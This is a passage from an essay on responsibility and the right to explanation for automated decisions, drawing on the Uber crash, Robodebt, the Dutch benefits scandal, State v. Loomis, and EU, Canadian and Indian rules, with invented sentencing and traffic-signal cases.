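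Blame can also fall on a person who could do very little. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Crash investigators found that the car's software was not designed to expect pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation, while prosecutors did not charge Uber.

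Vasquez was partly at fault, but the company had given her the dull job of watching a car that nearly always drove itself and relied on her to notice the one moment when it didn't. A judge who must approve 30 recommended sentences in a morning is in a similar position. Explicit reasons help the judge if they give her a real chance to find a mistake. If she has 90 seconds for each file, they may only strengthen the case against her, because the log will show that the faulty reason was on her screen.

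### Childcare benefits and Robodebt

Two government scandals show how responsibility was divided in practice. In the Netherlands, the tax office paid childcare benefit in advance and checked claims later. Parliament had passed a strict law and, after a fraud scandal in 2013, pressed for tougher enforcement. The tax office read the law as requiring parents to repay the whole year's benefit if they could not prove they had paid a small part of the cost themselves. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019.

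The tax office also used a risk model to choose which claims its staff should examine. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the model learned from past cases and treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Staff who received a high-risk file got no explanation of the score. This was a moral accountability gap, since an official could not have told a mother why he was investigating her. But the model only selected files. People had written the law, chosen the harsh interpretation and refused many parents a repayment plan. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, warned in a memo that the office had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but her superiors did not act on it.

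The whole Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021, two months before an election was due, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte returned to office afterwards. Prosecutors decided not to charge the tax office or its staff. The data protection authority fined the tax office, but the fine moved public money from one part of the state to another. Parents whom the tax office had wrongly made to repay tens of thousands of euros, some of whom lost their homes, became entitled to at least €30,000 each, though many waited years for a full settlement.

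Australia's Robodebt scheme used a fixed calculation, not machine learning. From 2015 to 2019, the welfare department compared the earnings people had reported each fortnight with their annual income from tax records, divided by 26. If a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefit for the other half, her annual income of A$26,000 was treated as A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had earned nothing. The department then told people like her that they owed money unless they could prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years before.

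Parliament never authorised this method. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that it did not comply with the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet the next year said no new legislation was needed. A royal commission found in 2023 that the minister responsible, Scott Morrison, had allowed cabinet to be misled, which he denies. The department built most of the system itself, so it could not blame a supplier. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told the head of the department in 2017 that the scheme was raising false debts, but it continued for more than two years afterwards.

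The government repaid or cancelled about A$1.8 billion in debts, and in 2025 agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. An inquiry found that 12 public servants had broken their code of conduct a total of 97 times. Most had already left the service, so the government could not demote or fine them. Morrison had become prime minister while the scheme was running. The royal commission referred six people to the national anti-corruption commission, which at first declined to investigate them but reversed that decision in February 2025. The people with false debts suffered the heaviest consequences, and some of their families told the royal commission that the debts had contributed to suicides.

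Matthias's argument explains very little of this. In both countries someone inside the government knew about the problem and said so, so those who received the warnings had no good excuse of ignorance. The failures were mostly of active responsibility, because nobody who heard a warning had a clear duty to stop the system, and of public accountability, because it took parliament, courts or a royal commission years to get answers. Explicit moral reasoning might have helped a little. It would have been hard to defend a published rule that a parent must lose €10,000 for failing to prove a payment of €100. But Robodebt's rule was simple, and stating it did not stop its use. Recording who chose a rule helps little unless somebody also has the power and duty to suspend it.

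### A woman on a crossing

An invented case shows how a city might divide these duties beforehand. Ruth is 79 and walks at 0.8 metres a second. She starts across a 12-metre road when the pedestrian signal turns green, and she needs 15 seconds to reach the other side. The signal allows ten seconds and can add five more if a sensor detects somebody still in the road.

The council has treated these five seconds as a matter of convenience. It has set the controller to add them only if they delay other people by no more than 300 person-seconds in total. This time 24 people are waiting in cars and 40 in a bus, so the delay would be 64 × 5 = 320 person-seconds, and the controller does not add the extra time. After ten seconds Ruth has walked eight metres. Two seconds later the cars get a green light, and one of them hits her.

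The log records the calculation and 41 similar refusals at the same crossing in the previous month, but nobody has the job of reading it. The table lists what each person or body should have done before the injury and what they must do afterwards.

| Role | Who | Duty before the injury | Duty afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the weight | The council's transport committee | Ask which pedestrians the 300 limit would leave in the road | Explain the choice in public and make the extra time a fixed safety rule |
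| Built it | The supplier | Warn the city that traffic delay could override a safety margin | Hand over the design records and correct the software everywhere |
| Tested it | Testers independent of the supplier | Try the crossing with slow walkers and wheelchair users | Publish the tests, including any that assumed everyone walks at 1.2 metres a second |
| Watched it | The control-room operator | Respond to the alarms on the screen | Report what the screen showed |
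| Could stop it | The city's head of signals | Make sure someone reads the log, and switch a dangerous junction to fixed timings | Say what she knew about the 41 refusals and when |
| Must compensate | The city | Insure itself or set money aside | Pay Ruth without making her prove who was at fault, then recover any share that others owe |

The driver also had a duty to look before moving off, so his insurer may owe part of the compensation. But the city should not make Ruth wait while the insurers argue.

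The table specifies who must explain and who must pay, but blame depends on facts it can't contain. If the head of signals saw the 41 refusals and left the junction alone, she is seriously to blame. If the testers reported the danger and the committee ignored them, the committee is seriously to blame. If the supplier knew that other cities treated the extra time as a fixed rule and kept quiet to win the contract, it deserves much of the blame. Everyone may have taken reasonable care, in which case nobody deserves much blame, but that is hard to believe when the controller was weighing a woman's safe passage against five seconds of delay for 64 people.

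The city should say publicly that the operator was not at fault, because she had neither the information nor the time to prevent the injury. Her screen showed traffic queues but not refused extensions, and she had two seconds between the refusal and the green light. She is still the easiest person to blame, because she was on duty and her name is on the shift record.

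## Giving reasons to the people affected and hearing their challenges

The inquiry into Ruth's injury can spend months reading the logs and questioning everyone. Callum, the 19-year-old burglar, starts his sentence today, and in England he would have only 28 days to apply for permission to appeal.

### What Callum needs to know

Callum needs to be told that the judge used a sentencing tool, or he won't think to question it. He needs the facts it relied on, because a clerk may have entered another man's conviction. He needs to know what standard it applied, such as the rule that youth reduces blame, and how much that standard changed his sentence, because an appeal is worthwhile over six months but probably not over a week. He also needs access to someone who can change the result, since a helpline that can only explain his sentence is little use to him.

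Suppose the judge follows the tool's recommendation of 21 months, and the court hands Callum this:

> Main factors in your result: age (31%), previous convictions (24%), type of offence (22%), employment (9%).

It could have given him this instead:

> The starting point for burgling an empty house is 24 months. The guidelines take off six because you are 19 and therefore less to blame, which leaves 18. Your risk of reoffending would have added eight, but the guidelines do not let risk raise a sentence more than three months above what the offence deserves. The judge agreed with the result, 21 months. You can ask the appeal court to correct these facts, or to rule that your risk should not have counted.

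The first text is the kind of explanation software engineers often produce, a list of the inputs that most influenced the output. The second is a justification, because it gives the considerations that are supposed to make the sentence right and how much each one counts. The list may be accurate, but Callum can't tell from it whether his age helped or hurt him, or why a burglar without a job should serve longer.

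Such lists can also hide what Callum would want to challenge. Without the cap, his youth would have taken six months off because it made him less to blame and added six because it made him a higher risk. A program that measures influence by changing one input at a time would report that his age made no difference. That is true of the total, but it hides two large adjustments, and he would like to keep the first and contest the second.

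A justification can also mislead if it did not affect the figure, as when the burglary tool cited remorse but was responding to guilty pleas. The court should therefore give Callum only reasons that have passed the deletion test. Those reasons may still be bad, but any objection he makes to them will address what actually determined his sentence.

### State v. Loomis

The best-known challenge to a sentencing tool began in La Crosse, Wisconsin, in 2013. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The tool, COMPAS, rated him high-risk on all three of its scales, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison followed by five years' supervision.

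Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process in three ways. He couldn't check its accuracy because the supplier kept its method secret. The score was based on how groups of people behave, while he was entitled to an individual sentence. It also took his sex into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in 2016. It pointed out that Loomis could check the answers behind his score, which came from public records or from him. It accepted that including sex made the forecast more accurate, and found no proof that the judge had relied on Loomis's sex. The judge had also said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

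But the Wisconsin court limited what judges may do with these scores. A judge may consider one when assessing, for example, whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. She may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and she must give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any pre-sentence report containing a COMPAS score must warn her that:

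- the method is secret, so nobody can tell her how the tool weighs its factors;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring;
- its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

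Loomis therefore had notice, most of the facts and a court that could change his sentence, but he did not know the standard or its weight. He could have shown that an answer was wrong, but not that COMPAS had given a correct answer too much weight. The warnings do little to fill this gap. According to the Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, the warnings don't tell judges how strong the criticisms are, so a judge can't work out how far to discount the score. The requirement for independent reasons is also easy to satisfy, because a judge swayed by the score can nearly always find something else in the file to cite.

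Publishing the weights would answer Loomis's complaint about secrecy, but it would not make every explicit tool lawful in Wisconsin. A judge there probably could not add eight months to Callum's term because of a COMPAS score, even if the guidelines stated the rule openly.

### Reasons that a judge can defend

The Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira sees a problem beyond secrecy. Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026) sets out the argument that giving reasons is part of what makes a court's decision binding, not just an added safeguard. On this view, a court may bind the parties only if a human judge has written a justification for the particular case, can defend it, and leaves it open to review. Statistical systems produce correlations, which are not reasons about a particular case however accurate they are on average. De Oliveira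 concludes that software may support a judge's decision but not replace it, and would test each use by asking whether the judge's own reasoning is still "the operative legal act".

This is convincing about a tool like Malaysia's. A magistrate who adopts ten months because the software recommended it can give the defendant no reason except that other magistrates did something similar. It is less convincing about an explicit tool, which can provide reasons that a defendant can dispute, such as four months off for remorse. The judge still has to decide whether this burglar is really sorry and whether the rule suits his case. It also can't be necessary for a judge to write every part of the justification herself, since a mandatory minimum set by a legislature binds the offender even if she thinks it too long.

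Sceptics reply that human reasons are often incomplete or invented afterwards. In 1929 the American judge Joseph Hutcheson admitted that he decided cases by a "hunch" and then looked for reasons to support it. In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall and their colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly swapped the photographs. People usually failed to notice, and many justified their choice by describing the face they had rejected. None of the federal judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment mentioned sympathy for the general, although it seems to have affected their decisions. If judges' reasons are unreliable, it may seem unfair to reject a machine for the same fault.

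The evidence is good, but it mainly shows that written reasons are a poor guide to what caused a decision. They have other uses, even when the judge started from a hunch. If she writes that Callum deserves more punishment because he chose an elderly couple's house, his lawyer can prove that nobody lived there. The judge will also find it awkward to treat the next burglar who does the same differently. American judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they tried to justify their first view, failed and changed their minds.

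A language model's reasons have these uses only if somebody stands by them. If a model can argue equally well for 16 months and for 28, its reasons give Callum something to dispute, but no judge has committed herself to them. De Oliveira's argument therefore gives a court good grounds to refuse any recommendation that the judge can't defend in her own words. The sceptics' evidence supports comparing judges' decisions in similar cases as well as reading their reasons.

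### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act puts its strictest ordinary duties on "high-risk" systems, and an annex lists many of them. One entry covers systems that help courts research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts, which would include sentencing support. Another covers safety components in road traffic management.

A signal controller may or may not be a safety component. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, excludes systems used solely for purposes such as efficiency or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Software that suggests timings for engineers to review would probably escape the high-risk rules. The controller at Ruth's crossing would almost certainly be covered, since it decided whether to release traffic while she was still in the road.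 Many controllers fall between these two, such as those in which the AI divides up the green time and separate hardware prevents conflicting greens.

For systems that do qualify, the duties differ considerably:

| Duty | Sentencing tool | Traffic safety component |
|---|---|---|
| Trained people with authority to oversee and override it | Yes | Yes |
| Logs kept for at least six months | Yes | Yes |
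| Telling people that the system helped decide their case | Yes | Rarely relevant, since it decides nobody's individual case |
| Assessing its effect on fundamental rights before use | Yes, for public bodies | No |
| Explaining an individual decision on request | Yes | No |

The supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, and disregard or stop it. Callum's sentence lasts 21 months, so six months is a short time to keep logs, and a court should keep its records at least until he has served his sentence.

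The duties in the table's first four rows were due to apply from August 2026, but the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then. Systems already in use in December 2027 are exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A court that installed a sentencing tool in November 2027 might therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the duties applied.

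The last row, Article 86, covers people subject to a decision that relies on a high-risk system's output, has legal or similarly significant effects, and in their view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 86 AI Act Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, they can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". A court could read that phrase as requiring a justification or only something like Callum's list of percentages. The article expressly excludes road traffic and other critical infrastructure.

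It is also unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The European Commission's *Article 86* places it in the chapter on monitoring and remedies, which the amendment did not postpone, so the right has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

### Data protection and the EU court

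As the research programme AlgoSoc explains, Article 86 matters only where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not already give someone a right to an explanation. The GDPR generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws that include safeguards. People subject to such decisions are entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved.

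Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened these rights. One, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German agency whose credit score had led a lender to refuse a loan. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An organisation therefore can't avoid the law just by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests.

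In the case behind the second ruling, from February 2025, a phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a mathematical formula was not enough. It also set out the kind of rule that would have helped Loomis: if the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

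The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how different personal data would have changed the result. This is often useful, but it would not have helped Callum in the version without the cap, where changing his age from 19 to 35 did not affect the result.

Neither ruling applies directly to a criminal sentence. The separate directive on data in criminal justice forbids fully automated decisions with adverse legal effects unless the law authorises them and provides at least a right to human intervention. It contains no equivalent right to information about the logic, so Article 86 may eventually matter more to a burglar being sentenced than to a borrower. Neither the directive nor the GDPR offers much to someone kept waiting at a crossing, because the signal controller counts people without deciding anything about them as individuals.

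### Canada and India

Canada's rules are closer to what Callum needs, but they don't cover courts. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to give notice in plain language before a decision, explain afterwards how and why they made it, offer some means of recourse, and publish an assessment of the system's impact. In the version introduced in 2023, departments explaining a refusal had to give the criteria, the system's output and a justification for the decision, which treats justification as distinct from explanation. The assessment gives each system one of four impact levels, and a person must make the final decision at the top two.

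The directive covers decisions such as who may enter Canada or receive a benefit, according to the Government of Canada's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*. The government's *Progress on AI in government* reports that amendments in June 2025 strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials. The directive does not cover a city's traffic signals, but the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* encourages departments to comply voluntarily when AI supports policy decisions. A city council could also comply voluntarily when choosing the weights for its junctions.

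India has proposed the most specific rules for courts. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) appeared as a draft on 3 June. An association of advocates who practise before the court urged caution in July, according to LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026). The rules were still a draft on 24 November, when the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) described them.

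Under the draft, a system counts as explainable only if it can explain its reasoning, factors and weightings in terms a litigant without technical knowledge can understand. Courts must declare their own use of AI. A judge must independently evaluate any advice on sentencing, and no court may use an opaque system that could materially affect someone's liberty. The draft also bans risk scores for any purpose, including bail and predicting reoffending, and nobody may relax this ban. COMPAS would therefore be unlawful, and Callum would get the 18 months he deserves with nothing added for risk. The EU's Act is more permissive because it bans predictions of crime only when they rest solely on profiling or personality traits.

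Indian courts might also have to reject tools that predict what a judge would decide, because the draft forbids using AI for "dispute-outcome prediction". An explicit tool that applied published guidelines would have a better chance of approval.

The remedies are weaker than the bans. The special grievance procedure covers only harm from prohibited uses, so if a permitted tool mistook a defendant for an older man, he would have to rely on an ordinary appeal. Audits must take place in-house, and the court may not share source code or data with outside auditors, so the defence could not have its own expert check the software. Under the draft, only the officer who uses AI is accountable for the decision, and she can't plead that the system was opaque. That should discourage careless reliance, but it may hold a judge responsible for faults she could not have found.

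### An appeal and a public complaint

All these rights to an explanation depend on someone having received a decision. Nobody gets a letter when the traffic lights on the way to school are changed to favour cars. Suppose new timings add 12 seconds to each wait at a crossing that people use 4,000 times a day. Together they lose almost 4,900 hours a year. Someone who crosses twice a day loses less than two and a half hours a year, too little to justify hiring a lawyer. She also can't tell from her own waits whether the timings have changed or she has been unlucky.

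| | Sentence | Signal timing |
|---|---|---|
| Records | The facts entered, the version of the rules, the recommendation, and the judge's reasons for following or rejecting it | The weights and limits in force on each date, and the average and longest waits at each crossing |
| Who can start a review | The offender or the prosecution | Any resident, councillor or local group, or the city itself when waits pass a published limit |
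| Who decides | An appeal court | The transport committee, with an ombudsman or court to check that it followed the law |
| Remedy | A new sentence, and a check of other cases with the same fault | New timings, with compensation for anyone injured |

Schmitz and Bryson point out that a digital system won't necessarily produce the records needed for accountability or prevent people from altering them later. A public body has to require both in the contract.

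Speed matters most for Callum. If prisoners serve half their sentence, his 21-month sentence means ten and a half months in prison, and an 18-month sentence would mean nine. If he wins his appeal after ten months in prison, he has already served a month too long. An appeal court could first hear appeals against short sentences where the tool's record shows a plain error, such as the wrong date of birth.

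An appeal corrects only one sentence, though the same fault in the tool may have affected many others. Suppose a fault added three months to each of 400 sentences, and one offender in 20 appealed. Even if every appeal succeeded, 380 people would still have the extra time on their sentences, 95 years in total. If the tool's rules are explicit, the court could rerun every case under the corrected rule, list the sentences that might change and notify those offenders. A judge would still have to review each one, since the original judge may have departed from the tool's recommendation.

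People at a crossing, by contrast, need a way to challenge the policy without first proving serious harm to themselves. Ed Bridges of Cardiff brought such a challenge after police scanned his face in public using facial recognition, though the effect on him was slight. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found the use of the system unlawful, partly because the police had never properly checked whether it was biased by race or sex. If the law required a council to consider slow walkers before setting its crossing times, a resident might similarly ask a court whether it had done so. The court could make the council decide again, but would not choose the weights itself.

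Most complaints should not need to go to court. The city could publish the waiting times at each crossing every month, along with any refusals to extend the crossing time. Had the city done this, anyone who looked would have seen the 41 refusals at Ruth's crossing before the car hit her. If residents complain, an engineer could replay a recorded week with different weights and show the committee who would gain and who would lose. If the complaint is about danger, the city should switch to a safer timing until the committee decides.

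The number of complaints is a poor measure of the problem. Katherine Levine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer studied planning meetings in Massachusetts and found that the people who spoke were older, more often male and more likely to own their homes than other residents. A committee that responded only to complaints could move delay to streets whose residents don't attend meetings. It should rely mainly on the measured waits, and ask people at the worst crossings what the waiting is like.

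After hearing the pedestrians, the committee may still keep the timings, perhaps because a shorter wait for them would delay 2,000 bus passengers. It should then publish that reason with the figures and a date for the next review. Pedestrians who think the bus passengers' time was given too much weight can vote against the councillors who chose that weight.
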